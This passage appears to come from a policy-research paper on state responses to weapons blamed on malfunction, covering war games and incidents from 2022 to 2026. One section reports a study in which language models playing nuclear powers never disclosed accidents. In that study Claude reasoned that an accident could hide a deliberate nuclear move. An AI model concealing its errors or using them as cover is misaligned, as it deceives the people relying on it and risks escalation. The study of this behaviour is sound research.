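A suitable survey experiment would tell respondents that another state's armed boat had sunk one of their country's patrol boats. Half would read that the attacking boat could fire by itself, and half that a sailor controlled it from shore. Within each half, some would read that the other government blamed a malfunction, and the rest that it said nothing. Respondents would then choose a response, such as accepting an apology, demanding compensation, expelling diplomats or raiding a naval base. They would also estimate the chance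 that someone had ordered the attack, because people may support restraint even if they don't believe the malfunction claim.

The main test would be whether the plea reduces support for a raid more when the boat is autonomous. If the extra reduction were 10 percentage points, researchers would need about 780 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 3,100 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. That is about 20 times the size of Feier and colleagues' experiment and about a third of the size of Jungherr and colleagues' survey.

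Further groups could read how often boats of that type malfunction, which would show whether their suspicion changes as much as Bayes' rule implies. Others could read that the owner had ordered every similar boat back to port or had offered to open its engagement records. Asking citizens of the country that owns the boat about the same sinking would directly measure how the two publics differ. A sample of officers, diplomats and legislators would show whether people with experience of crises respond differently.

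A money game could test whether the excuse of a malfunction tempts people to attack. One player would choose whether to take money from another, but the money would sometimes be taken because of a random fault even if the player chose not to take it. The victim would know how often faults occur but would see only the loss and a message from the first player, and could pay to punish that player. This would combine the hidden chance in Andreoni and Bernheim's experiment with the punishment in Bartling and Fischbacher's. Raising the fault rate from 5 to 25 per cent would test the prediction from Baliga and colleagues' model that more malfunctions lead to more deliberate attacks.

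Neither design would reproduce how a government decides when it has several hours, conflicting reports and an opponent who is also making decisions. War games, in which teams play the two governments and respond to each other, can include more of that pressure, but with far fewer participants.

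## War games and simulated crises with autonomous systems

Unlike most survey respondents, players in a war game argue with colleagues before they choose a response, and in some games an opponent also makes moves. Several recent games have centered on a machine's actions or the loss of a machine.

### Signals from crewed and uncrewed forces

RAND, an American research institute, ran a war game and described it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). The game was set in a future where China dominated the region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and every side had AI and autonomous systems. It suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crews with machines did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment.

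Players also put their systems on different autonomy settings to show resolve. If A did this with its boats, it would have to announce the setting, because B cannot see it from outside. The announcement would work like Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", and A would be harder to believe if it later blamed a malfunction.

In the war game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Yuna Wong said in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), that the machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage. The researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other and nobody would care. Instead, people died in the game, and Wong recalled that "it was a different game after that".

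If A's boats escalated while working normally, A could truthfully say that nobody intended the result, but its engineers would have no malfunction to show B. RAND's observations come from a single game, so they cannot show how often this would happen.

### Losing a machine or losing a crew

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran the same game seven times, changing only whether the aircraft in the scenario had a crew. The 28 players, all with military experience, formed teams of three to five. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a drone, and the other three read that it had a crew of four, all of whom died.

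None of the drone teams recommended military strikes. They preferred steps such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams choosing strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew.

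In a survey experiment, 158 American officers also favoured a harsher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot was rescued or captured. Lin-Greenberg also compares two real events. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

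Katunia fired on purpose, so these games show how much deaths matter when nobody doubts the cause. B's patrol boat had a crew, so B's government is in the same position as the teams that chose strikes. But A's boat had nobody aboard, so B could sink it and expect a milder reaction than if it raided a naval base. Sinking it by mistake would also do less harm. In the earlier threshold formula, if b stays at 1 and c falls from 3 to 1, B needs to be only 50 per cent sure that there was an order, instead of 75 per cent.

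A drawback of milder reactions is that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation, as Lin-Greenberg showed with another war game. Repeated losses could also exhaust the owner's patience, especially if its fleet is small.

### When the players' own weapon misfires

In a larger game, the weapon that went wrong belonged to the players' own side. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president during a crisis near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI system that defends ships. Regardless of their advice, the president then switched it on, and a destroyer opened fire on Chinese maritime militia vessels and killed fishermen aboard. The organisers told every team that the weapon had not performed as intended, so the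 players were in the position of A's government after a genuine malfunction.

The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy in tests (70 to 85 per cent or 95 to 99 per cent) and the quality of the crew's training. Neither had a significant effect on the human teams, but China's behaviour after the shooting did. Some teams read that Beijing was using the incident to assert control over Taiwan's seas and airspace, while others read that it had condemned the shooting but called for calm.

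The probability that a team took aggressive action after the misfire was 94 per cent if it had chosen aggressive orders beforehand and 65 per cent if it had chosen de-escalatory ones. The researchers defined aggression broadly enough to include acting to preserve the status quo. Still, a government whose weapon has misfired may well strengthen its forces while insisting that the shooting was an accident, and the victim will see both. Teams could choose diplomacy or information operations, but the list of responses had no separate option for showing China evidence of the fault.

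*How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a journalist's account of taking part, describes a version that Stanford's Hoover Institution ran in autumn 2025 with the roles reversed. The players acted as Chinese military leaders deciding whether to use a system that had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. Every group kept a person in the loop throughout the crisis, but in the script the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American soldiers. A state can therefore require human approval in good faith and still have to explain why its system fired.

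CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on games that the Washington think tank ran in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers randomly varied how much players knew about a rival power's use of AI. The players' uncertainty was closer to B's, but it concerned the rival's general reliance on AI, not the cause of a particular shot. In the Hoover games, the organisers fixed the cause and told the owner's side what it was. No players in these games had to judge, as a victim's government, whether a sinking was an accident.

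### Accidents that only one side knows about

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) hid the cause from the victim, but the players were language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides declared an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had declared. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

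Any move at the nuclear level, starting with an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, could cause an accident. The chance was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on whether the player had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. When an accident happened, the program replaced the chosen move with an action one to three steps more violent. The player who had made the move learned of the accident, but the opponent saw only the result.

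The 46 accidents, about one for every seven turns, affected 18 of the 21 games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes in the other. Both of these accidents came on the last turn, so its opponent, Gemini, could not respond.

After an accident, the instructions prompted the model to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever said that a move had been unintended. In one game, Claude reasoned that its undisclosed accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move, because the opponent would see both as parts of one strategy. Gemini planned to benefit from looking more reckless than it was.

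A's government would have more reason to speak up than these models did. The games rewarded territorial gains and had no voters, allies or courts that an apology might influence. The models also seemed unwilling to concede anything. In roughly 650 moves, none of them chose any of the eight options for backing down, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender.

Opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character instead of their circumstances. Jervis described a similar bias in governments. The paper quotes examples of these misreadings but does not count them.

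The models had some good reasons to suspect intent. At the middle and upper levels of the ladder, Claude went beyond its declared intention in 60 to 70 per cent of its moves, while the chance of an accident on any one move was at most 15 per cent. An opponent who assumed that a surprising move by Claude was deliberate would therefore usually have been right. The program also encouraged suspicion by marking large gaps between declaration and action as "MAJOR ESCALATION beyond signal" and keeping a longer-lasting list of them under a heading about past deceptions.

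GPT-5.2 once suggested that Claude might be unable to control its own escalation. Payne treats this as a misjudgment, because Claude was exceeding its declared intentions on purpose. So a model could mistake an accident for a deliberate act, or deliberate escalation for a loss of control. B has to avoid both mistakes.

Opponents reduced their own level of violence after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves. Payne does not separate accidents from chosen moves in this figure, so it cannot show whether opponents responded to the two differently. There is little reason to expect that they did, since they had no information to tell an accident from a chosen move.

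Payne explains in the main text that accidents produced both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks in the games, but several footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose them. If A's engagement records stored only what a boat did, and not the command it had received, they could mislead B's inspectors in a similar way.

### How much weight the games can bear

Lin-Greenberg warns that a war game can show that a decision is plausible but cannot predict what will happen in a real crisis. Seven games are enough to reveal a very large difference, such as none of four teams in one group against all three in the other, but would probably miss a moderate one. If 80 per cent of teams playing B would strike back when A's boats had a good safety record, and 40 per cent would when the boats often malfunctioned, researchers would need about 23 teams in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The 48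 teams in Lamparth and colleagues' game would have been enough.

Players also know that nobody will die. Lin-Greenberg notes that low stakes and short timelines may make them more willing to take risks than they would be in office. The time limit matters particularly when one side claims a malfunction. B's government might hold back for a week while divers recover the wreckage, but a team with 30 minutes has no reason to wait for evidence that won't arrive before the game ends.

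The organisers' choices also shape the results. Lin-Greenberg left out an opposing team so that researchers would not have to judge who had won each exchange, but as a result Katunia could never apologise, explain or strike again. Payne set the accident rate far higher than a navy would tolerate in its boats. This produced plenty of accidents to study, but the results cannot be used to estimate how often a real crisis would include one.

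A researcher could run thousands of war games with language models at low cost, but it is unclear whom the models represent. In Payne's study, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, though no government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In Lamparth and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the models' choices.

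The evidence is mixed on whether models are more warlike than people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and reports similar results for 12 newer models. But in a Taiwan crisis game that George Mason University hosted in December 2023, adapted from one developed at Stanford, the human players kept escalating while the AI played defensively, according to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024).

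Abstraction may explain some of the violence. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis by the scholar John Emery that highly abstract, computer-assisted games lead to more escalation because they hide the human and moral consequences of fighting. Human players and models both get only a number for the sailors in the water, whereas B's cabinet would see the sailors' faces on television.

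Payne's results matter more directly if governments use such models as advisers. A model that mistook accidents for aggression would push B towards a false accusation, even if B's ministers would not have made one on their own. Newer models might do better, but only a test with hidden accidents would show whether they do.

Games can also bring up possibilities that their designers overlooked, and Wong, citing Schelling, thinks this is what they are good for. The formal models' reasoning about pleas assumes that an innocent A will say its boat malfunctioned, but in Payne's games, the side that had the accident kept quiet. Payne leaves open whether the models playing the games judged that ambiguity served their interests or were limited in how they communicated. If A's leaders also stayed silent after a real malfunction, B would be wrong to take their silence as an admission that they had ordered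 the sinking.

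## Incidents blamed on malfunction since 2022

The language models in Payne's games never explained their accidents, but governments usually comment when one of their weapons ends up in the wrong country. Most of the systems in the cases below did not choose their own targets. They include a piloted fighter, a drifting balloon and drones flying routes set by people. The cases therefore show how governments respond to claims of malfunction, but reveal little about how autonomous weapons behave.

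### An Indian missile in Pakistan

At 6.43 pm on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air defence centre picked up a fast object over Indian territory that suddenly turned towards Pakistan, according to the military statement in Indian Defence Industries' *Accidental Firing of BrahMos* (2022). *The missile incident and Indian misinformation*, from the Pakistani think tank CASS, adds that the object flew 124 kilometres into Pakistan at up to three times the speed of sound. It came down at Mian Channu in Punjab, damaging civilian property but killing nobody. At top speed it would have covered the 124 kilometres in a little over two minutes, so Pakistan's officers had no time to ask India for an explanation before it landed.

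Pakistan protested and published its radar account on 10 March. On 11 March, two days after the launch, India's defence ministry announced that "a technical malfunction led to the accidental firing of a missile" during routine maintenance. It called the event deeply regrettable and ordered an inquiry. The missile was a BrahMos, which India developed with Russia. Kimball, in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, notes that it was unarmed and that Pakistan did not fire back. Gluck (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Unarmed Missile into Pakistan*, reports that Pakistan condemned the launch but did not appear to threaten retaliation in public.

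Pakistan had some evidence of its own to support India's claim that the launch was an accident. There was only one missile, it carried no warhead, and it landed far from any military target, all of which made a deliberate attack less likely. Its sudden turn looked more suspicious, but a missile launched by accident may still fly a stored route, so the turn was consistent with both a deliberate launch and an accident.

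Five months later, India moved the blame from the missile to its crew. On 23 August the air force dismissed three officers whom it held primarily responsible, Janes (2022) reported. When one of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in court, a government lawyer replied that the misfire had embarrassed India and "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

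India's first statement was therefore wrong or incomplete about the cause, but it was apparently right about what mattered most to Pakistan, that nobody in authority had ordered the launch. An honest government may name the wrong cause in the first days because it has not finished investigating. B should not treat a change in A's story as proof of a lie, though a guilty A could take advantage of this to make a story more convincing once B had begun to doubt it.

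### A missile near a British aircraft

On 29 September 2022, two armed Russian Su-27 fighters spent about 90 minutes near an unarmed British RC-135 Rivet Joint, which intercepts radio signals, in international airspace over the Black Sea. One of the fighters released a missile. The incident became public on 20 October, when the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, told Parliament, according to King's College London's *Russian harassment of NATO aircraft and escalation risk*. Wallace had already contacted the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu. Overt Defense's *British Government Says Russian Aircraft Fired Missile Near British Spy Plane* (2022) reports that Wallace described the launch as probably accidental and not a deliberate attempt to escalate.

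Russia blamed a technical malfunction, and Britain publicly accepted that explanation. Voters learned of the missile and the explanation on the same day, so ministers did not face three weeks of demands for a response while they waited for Moscow's answer.

A year after the incident, the BBC's *Rogue Russian pilot tried to shoot down RAF aircraft in 2022* gave a different account, based on three senior Western defence sources. In this account, one pilot believed he had permission to fire and launched two missiles, the first of which simply missed. The Week's *Russian pilot 'tried to shoot down RAF plane'* adds that a Russian ground controller had used ambiguous words, to the effect of "you have the target". The other pilot did not think this was permission and swore at the first, who fired again anyway. The second missile fell from the wing, either because it malfunctioned or because the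 pilot aborted the launch.

The sources based their account on intercepted Russian communications, and the Associated Press noted that the Rivet Joint's crew would have been able to listen to them. If the account is right, the British government probably accepted Russia's claim of a malfunction despite having evidence against it. Its silence would then resemble the US government's silence about Soviet pilots in the Korean War.

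The pilot reportedly tried to shoot down an aircraft with up to 30 people on board because of a misunderstanding, rather than a plain order or a malfunction, and perhaps nobody in Moscow wanted it. In that case, Russia's claim of a malfunction would have been false about the first missile, but it would have correctly implied that the government did not intend the attack. If the second missile did malfunction, Russia also had a real fault to point to.

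Britain did not rely on the malfunction explanation alone, and sent two Typhoon fighters to escort another Rivet Joint over the Black Sea on 18 October. The Aviationist's *Russian Su-27 ‘Released Missile’ Near RAF Rivet Joint Aircraft Over Black Sea* (2022) shows the escort using flight-tracking data. Escorts may deter a deliberate attack, but they also add armed pilots who could misinterpret an ambiguous radio message.

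### Two deaths in Przewodów

On 15 November 2022, Russia fired about 100 missiles at Ukraine's energy system, and an explosion killed two men at a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village six kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Suspicion fell on Russia. Kyiv Independent's *Media* describes fears at the time that the war could grow into a wider conflict between Russia and NATO, of which Poland is a member.

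Poland and NATO concluded that the missile that killed two people in Przewodów, Poland, in 2022 was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile aimed at a Russian barrage. In September 2023, the Polish justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, announced that prosecutors had reached an "unequivocal opinion" that the missile was Ukrainian, according to The Moscow Times' *Poland says missile that killed 2 in 2022 was Ukrainian* (2023). According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Polish investigators say Ukrainian air defence missile fell in Przewodów* (2023), a Ukrainian battery probably fired two missiles at one target, and the second kept flying after the first hit it.

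The early suspicion of Russia was based on good evidence, since Russia was attacking western Ukraine that day and the wreckage came from a Russian-made S-300 missile. However, Ukraine also used S-300s, so investigators needed to find the launch site to determine who had fired the missile. Polish prosecutors reportedly identified a launch site on Ukrainian territory.

If NATO had struck Russian forces that night, it would have acted on a false accusation. The alliance instead took time to examine the evidence. It could wait because one missile in a border village did not threaten its ability to respond later, which is consistent with Schelling's argument about surprise attack.

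Przewodów also shows that an owner may have little to gain from proving its innocence. Polish prosecutors asked Ukraine for legal assistance and eventually suspended their inquiry because of "the lack of any cooperation from Ukraine", according to Amru's *The investigation into the fall of the rocket in Pshevodovo was suspended*. Nobody suspected Ukraine of attacking Poland on purpose, so full cooperation could have done little for Ukraine except confirm that its missile had killed two Poles.

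### A Chinese balloon over the United States

In early February 2023, the United States announced that a Chinese surveillance balloon was flying over its territory. China's Foreign Ministry quickly expressed regret. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Unintended Entry* (2023) describes a civilian airship, used mainly for meteorological research and with limited ability to steer, that westerly winds had carried far off its planned course. The ministry called the event force majeure, a legal term for events beyond anyone's control.

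American officials did not accept this. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, called off a planned trip to Beijing (Fortune, 2023), and on 4 February the United States shot the balloon down off South Carolina. Two days after expressing regret, China's Foreign Ministry protested against an "attack on a civilian unmanned airship by force" (*The Foreign Ministry Issues Statement on the US Claim*, 2023). By 15 February it was promising countermeasures against American sanctions (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on February 15, 2023*, 2023).

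China claimed that the balloon was for weather research and that wind had blown it over the United States. Evidence of surveillance equipment would refute the first claim but not the second, since wind can blow a spy balloon off course too. But if China were caught lying about the balloon's purpose, its explanation for the route would have little credibility.

Other balloons further weakened China's plea of force majeure. On 6 February China admitted that a second airship, over Latin America, was also Chinese and again blamed force majeure, according to OSW, a Polish research institute. Pentagon officials confirmed similar incidents with Chinese surveillance balloons under the current and previous administrations. Repeated incidents look more like a programme than a single stray balloon would, for the same reason that B's suspicion of A grows with each sinking.

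The balloon was slow and uncrewed, and the Pentagon did not consider it a danger to people on the ground. The American government could therefore take its time and choose where to shoot it down, which Pakistan could not do with the BrahMos missile.

### Russian drones over Poland

*Poland calls NATO meeting after downing Russian drones* (Hubenko, Ford and colleagues, 2025) reports that Poland counted 19 breaches of its airspace by drones, many of them from Belarus, on the night of 9 September 2025, during a Russian attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three. The Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* reports that the debris came from Russian drones, probably Gerberas, which can serve as decoys or carry explosives.

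Russia denied targeting Poland and implied that its drones could not fly that far. Its ally Belarus blamed jamming. European Pravda's *Belarus claims that it shot down some drones that veered off course* (2025) quotes the Belarusian chief of staff, Pavel Muraveiko, as saying that drones had lost their way because both sides were using electronic warfare, meaning radio jamming and false navigation signals. He added that Belarus had warned Poland and Lithuania and had destroyed some of the drones.

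The excuse had some basis, because Ukrainian countermeasures had previously sent Russian Shahed drones into Belarus (European Pravda, *Belarusian leader denies responsibility for drones that flew into Poland and Lithuania*, 2025). Baliga and colleagues' reasoning about false flags implies that this precedent also made jamming a good cover for a deliberate flight.

President Donald Trump suggested that the Russian drone flights into Poland could have been a mistake. Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk replied that they were not, "And we know that", according to Radio Moldova's *Polish officials deny Russian drones entered by mistake*. The same report cites a German news agency's claim that at least one drone was heading for an airport in Rzeszów that handles military aid for Ukraine. German Defence Minister Boris Pistorius also ruled out an error, telling lawmakers that the drones did not need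 this route to reach Ukraine and that, according to Polish information, they were armed (NPR, 2025).

The number of drones is strong evidence against individual malfunctions, because nineteen mechanical faults in one night would be an extraordinary coincidence. It is much weaker evidence against jamming, which can push a whole group of drones off course together. A better test is where the drones were programmed to go. If one of them had Rzeszów airport stored as its destination, the jamming explanation would fail for that drone.

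Poland asked its NATO allies for formal consultations under Article 4 of the alliance's treaty, a much milder step than calling on them to defend it. Shelest, a Ukrainian foreign policy analyst, warned on NPR that a weak reaction would encourage more such flights.

### Stray Ukrainian drones in 2026

In 2026 Ukraine's side gave the same excuse. Ukraine was attacking Russian oil facilities and ports near St Petersburg, and some of its drones came down in neighbouring NATO countries. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) lists crashes in Lithuania on 23 March, in Latvia and Estonia on 25 March, when one drone hit a power station chimney, and in Finland on 29 March. On 7 May a drone hit an empty oil tank in Rezekne, Latvia.

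Ukraine apologised and blamed Russian electronic warfare. After analysing the March incidents, its foreign ministry attributed them to jamming only "in some cases", according to European Pravda's *Ukraine apologises for drones entering Baltic states’ airspace* (2026). After the Rezekne strike, the foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, went further and accused Russia of diverting the drones deliberately, according to C4ISRNET's *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (2026).

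Baltic governments largely accepted this. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* states that investigators could not yet confirm the drones' origin, but that Russia was responsible because it was attacking Ukraine and using electronic warfare. Latvia also summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires. It was blaming Russia for the war that had led to the accident, so its judgment did not depend on who had launched the drones or why they had strayed.

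The accident led Latvia's defence minister to resign on 10 May, after criticism that the drones had flown deep into the country unopposed, and the prime minister to resign three days later. Estonia's foreign and defence ministers accepted that Ukraine meant no harm but publicly told it to control its drones better, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO shot down drone over Latvia. Russia's electronic warfare sent it there*.

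In October a drone damaged a moving car in Lithuania without hurting the person inside, and Ukraine apologised again and offered to share information (Daily Baltic, *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania*, 2026). On 11 November at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states in one night. NATO scrambled jets, and an alert covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026).

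By early December Estonia alone had counted 39 Ukrainian drones in its airspace on 12 days, and six of them fell on its territory. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) quotes the defence minister, Martin Herem, as saying that Ukraine denied using Estonian airspace on purpose and that nothing in the surviving debris contradicted this. Herem listed human or technical errors in setting the drones' routes, as well as Russian air defences, as possible causes. In ForUA's *Українські дрони випадково 39 разів залітали в Естонію* (2026), he added that nobody could confirm why one of the drones had left its course on 11 November and flown over Lithuania and Latvia into Estonia.

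### Accusing the country that was hit

Russia treated the same accidents as evidence of a plot. DFRLab's *Russian narratives about Baltic drone incursions miss Europe, land in Global South* (2026), drawing on the Latvian news organisation Re:Baltica, traces the story to 26 March, when a Kremlin-linked Telegram channel published a map of the supposed attack route. The channel claimed that the Baltic states had opened their airspace to Ukraine. DFRLab calls this false, and the Baltic governments deny it.

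In April, Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman then warned the Baltic states of "consequences" (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Russia threatens Baltic states with ‘consequences’*, 2026). On 19 May, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused Latvia of hosting Ukrainian drone troops at five bases and said it knew where Latvia's "decision-making centers" were (The Moscow Times, 2026). A day later, the Kremlin's spokesman said the military was preparing a response (The Moscow Times, *Russian Army Preparing ‘Appropriate’ Response After Latvia Accused of Hosting Ukrainian Drones*, 2026). In November, the foreign ministry made a similar accusation against Estonia (state news agency RIA Novosti, *Эстония предоставляет небо для пролетов украинских дронов, заявили в МИД*, 2026).

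Russia operates the jammers that probably diverted some of the drones, so it has better evidence than most that the flights were accidental, yet it still accuses the countries where they crashed. This differs from the formal models, in which a false accusation is an honest mistake by a victim with poor evidence. A government that wants a pretext can use someone else's malfunction. Estonia cannot prevent this by accepting Ukraine's explanation, because Russia can still reject it.

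### A Russian drone in Galați

On 29 May 2026, a Russian drone hit a ten-storey apartment block in Galați, Romania, near the Ukrainian border, slightly injuring a mother and her small child. The New Arab's *Russia accused of drone strike in Romania, Putin hits back* calls it the first drone hit on a residential building outside Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russian drone struck by Ukrainian air defences crashes into Romanian apartment block* (2026), Romania's government called it a "serious and irresponsible escalation" and expelled Russian diplomatic staff, but soon had to withdraw its claim that the attack was deliberate.

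President Nicușor Dan said the drone was one of 43 attacking Ukrainian ports on the Danube and had swerved into Romania after Ukrainian defences hit it over the town of Reni, according to Radio Moldova's *Romanian President Dan attributes full blame to Moscow*. He still held Russia entirely responsible. On the day of the crash, a Romanian general told reporters that it "is not an attack from Russia against Romania", WNYC's *Russian drone launched against Ukraine crashes in Romania, injuring 2* reported. Romania thus blamed Russia without accusing it of intending to hit Romania, much as a strict-liability rule would.

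Russia could have truthfully blamed Ukrainian air defences for the drone that hit a Romanian apartment block, which would have cleared it of attacking Romania. But President Vladimir Putin would then have had to admit that a Russian drone had injured two Romanians. Instead, according to Newswav's *Russia accused of launching drone that hit apartment block in Romania*, he questioned whether the drone was Russian, demanded data, and pointed to the Ukrainian drones that had landed in the Baltic states. Those earlier accidents gave him this more attractive option, because by May it was well known that Ukrainian drones went astray. Romania's defence minister replied that the serial numbers were "undoubtedly" Russian.

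### The cases compared

| Case | Explanation offered | Outside evidence | First reaction | What came out later | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian missile in Pakistan, 2022 | Technical malfunction | Radar track, crash site | Protest and condemnation | India dismissed three officers | Diplomatic protest |
| Missile near British aircraft, 2022 | Technical malfunction | Reported radio intercepts | Public acceptance | Pilot reportedly misread a command | Fighter escorts |
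| Przewodów, 2022 | Stray interceptor, according to Poland and NATO | Wreckage, launch site | Suspicion of Russia | Prosecutors blamed a Ukrainian missile | Criminal inquiry |
| Chinese balloon, 2023 | Wind, force majeure | The balloon itself, earlier flights | Rejection | A second stray balloon | Shoot-down, sanctions |
| Drones over Poland, 2025 | Russian denial; Belarus blamed jamming | Debris, flight routes | Rejection by Poland and Germany | Reported flight towards Rzeszów | Shoot-downs, NATO consultations |
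| Ukrainian drones in the Baltic region, 2026 | Russian electronic warfare | Debris, known jamming | Acceptance, then impatience | Some causes still unconfirmed | Shoot-downs, Russian threats |
| Galați, 2026 | Russian denial | Serial numbers, radar track | Accusation of a deliberate attack | Ukrainian defences had hit the drone | Expulsion of diplomatic staff |

Belarus in 2025 and Ukraine in 2026 made nearly the same claim, that jamming had moved the drones, but got opposite reactions. A difference in how likely each side was to send drones deliberately could explain this without favouritism. Suppose that on a given night jamming has a 10 per cent chance of pushing Russian or Ukrainian drones over a border, and that the chance of a deliberate flight is 10 per cent for Russia into Poland and 0.5 per cent for Ukraine into Estonia, a friendly country. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a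 drone was sent on purpose would be 50 per cent for a Russian drone in Poland and about 5 per cent for a Ukrainian drone in Estonia.

Friendly governments may still judge too leniently. If Ukrainian planners took more risks with routes near the border than they admitted, Estonian officials who started from such a low estimate would need a lot of contrary evidence to notice. Herem's list of possible causes, which included errors in setting routes, was more careful than Ukraine's later statements.

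### Whether acceptance kept the peace

None of the seven cases led to fighting between the owner and the country where the weapon ended up, whether governments accepted the explanation, as Britain did, or rejected it, as the United States and Poland did. The cases therefore cannot show that accepting the explanation prevented a war. Seven cases are also too few to show that rejecting it is safe. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of starting a war, there would still have been an almost 50% chance that none did.

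The governments that accepted or tolerated an explanation also had the least to forgive. The BrahMos, the missile over the Black Sea and the stray drones in the Baltic states killed nobody. The only deaths were at Przewodów, where the missile belonged to a country that Poland was helping to defend itself. None of these governments had to decide whether to believe a rival whose weapon had killed its citizens, as B must after the sinking. Lin-Greenberg's war games suggest that such deaths make restraint much harder.

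The United States and Poland could also reject the explanation more easily than B could, because they could show their disbelief by shooting down machines with nobody aboard. B's patrol boat has already sunk, and A's armed boat may have returned to port. If B wants to punish A visibly, it may have to attack something with people in it.

The Black Sea incident is the best evidence that accepting a doubtful claim of malfunction can both calm a crisis and benefit the violator. Britain avoided a public confrontation with a nuclear power at a dangerous point in the war, and it kept flying. Russia avoided having to explain why a pilot had tried to kill up to 30 people because of a vague radio message. But if no leader had ordered the shot, Russia's gain was unplanned and consisted mainly of freedom from public pressure to correct its commands and discipline its pilots.

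The Baltic cases suggest a similar reward for carelessness. Ukraine had no reason to want a drone in a Lithuanian farm district, but it wanted to keep attacking Russian ports, and Baltic tolerance let it do so while the Baltic states carried part of the risk. Some of that tolerance is deliberate, since these governments want Ukraine to win, but it may not last. Baltic officials told Kyiv Independent that repeated incidents could gradually erode public support. Estonia's ministers accepted that the flights were accidental and asked for better control, but the 39 entries suggest that this did not solve the problem.

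Nobody can estimate from this list how often governments accept false pleas, because a false plea that nobody exposes looks the same as a true one. Doubts about Russia's claim of a technical malfunction became public only because the target was an aircraft built to intercept radio messages and people with access to the intercepts talked to journalists.

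## Incidents in which the machine's part is disputed

After the missile in Pakistan or the drone in Galați, investigators could look for a single fault or decision. The search is harder when software helps to choose targets, processes intelligence or publishes text, because a person and a program may both contribute to the act. People who know most of the facts can still disagree about whether the person or the program caused the harm.

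### Drones in Libya

In the spring of 2020, Libya's government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. Experts who monitor the arms embargo on Libya reported that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's convoys during the retreat (United Nations, 2021). They added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

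The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. An online casebook of the ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross, includes a description of it as a drone that a person can fly by hand or that can steer itself by machine vision. As the title of Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) suggests, some readers thought a machine might have killed people on its own for the first time. The experts' wording leaves several things open:

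- The word "or" does not tell readers which kind of drone attacked the convoys. The Tripoli government also had Turkish Bayraktar drones, which crews fly from the ground.
- The passage describes how someone had programmed the autonomous weapons, not what happened in a particular attack. A person could have picked the target before launch or flown the drone by hand.
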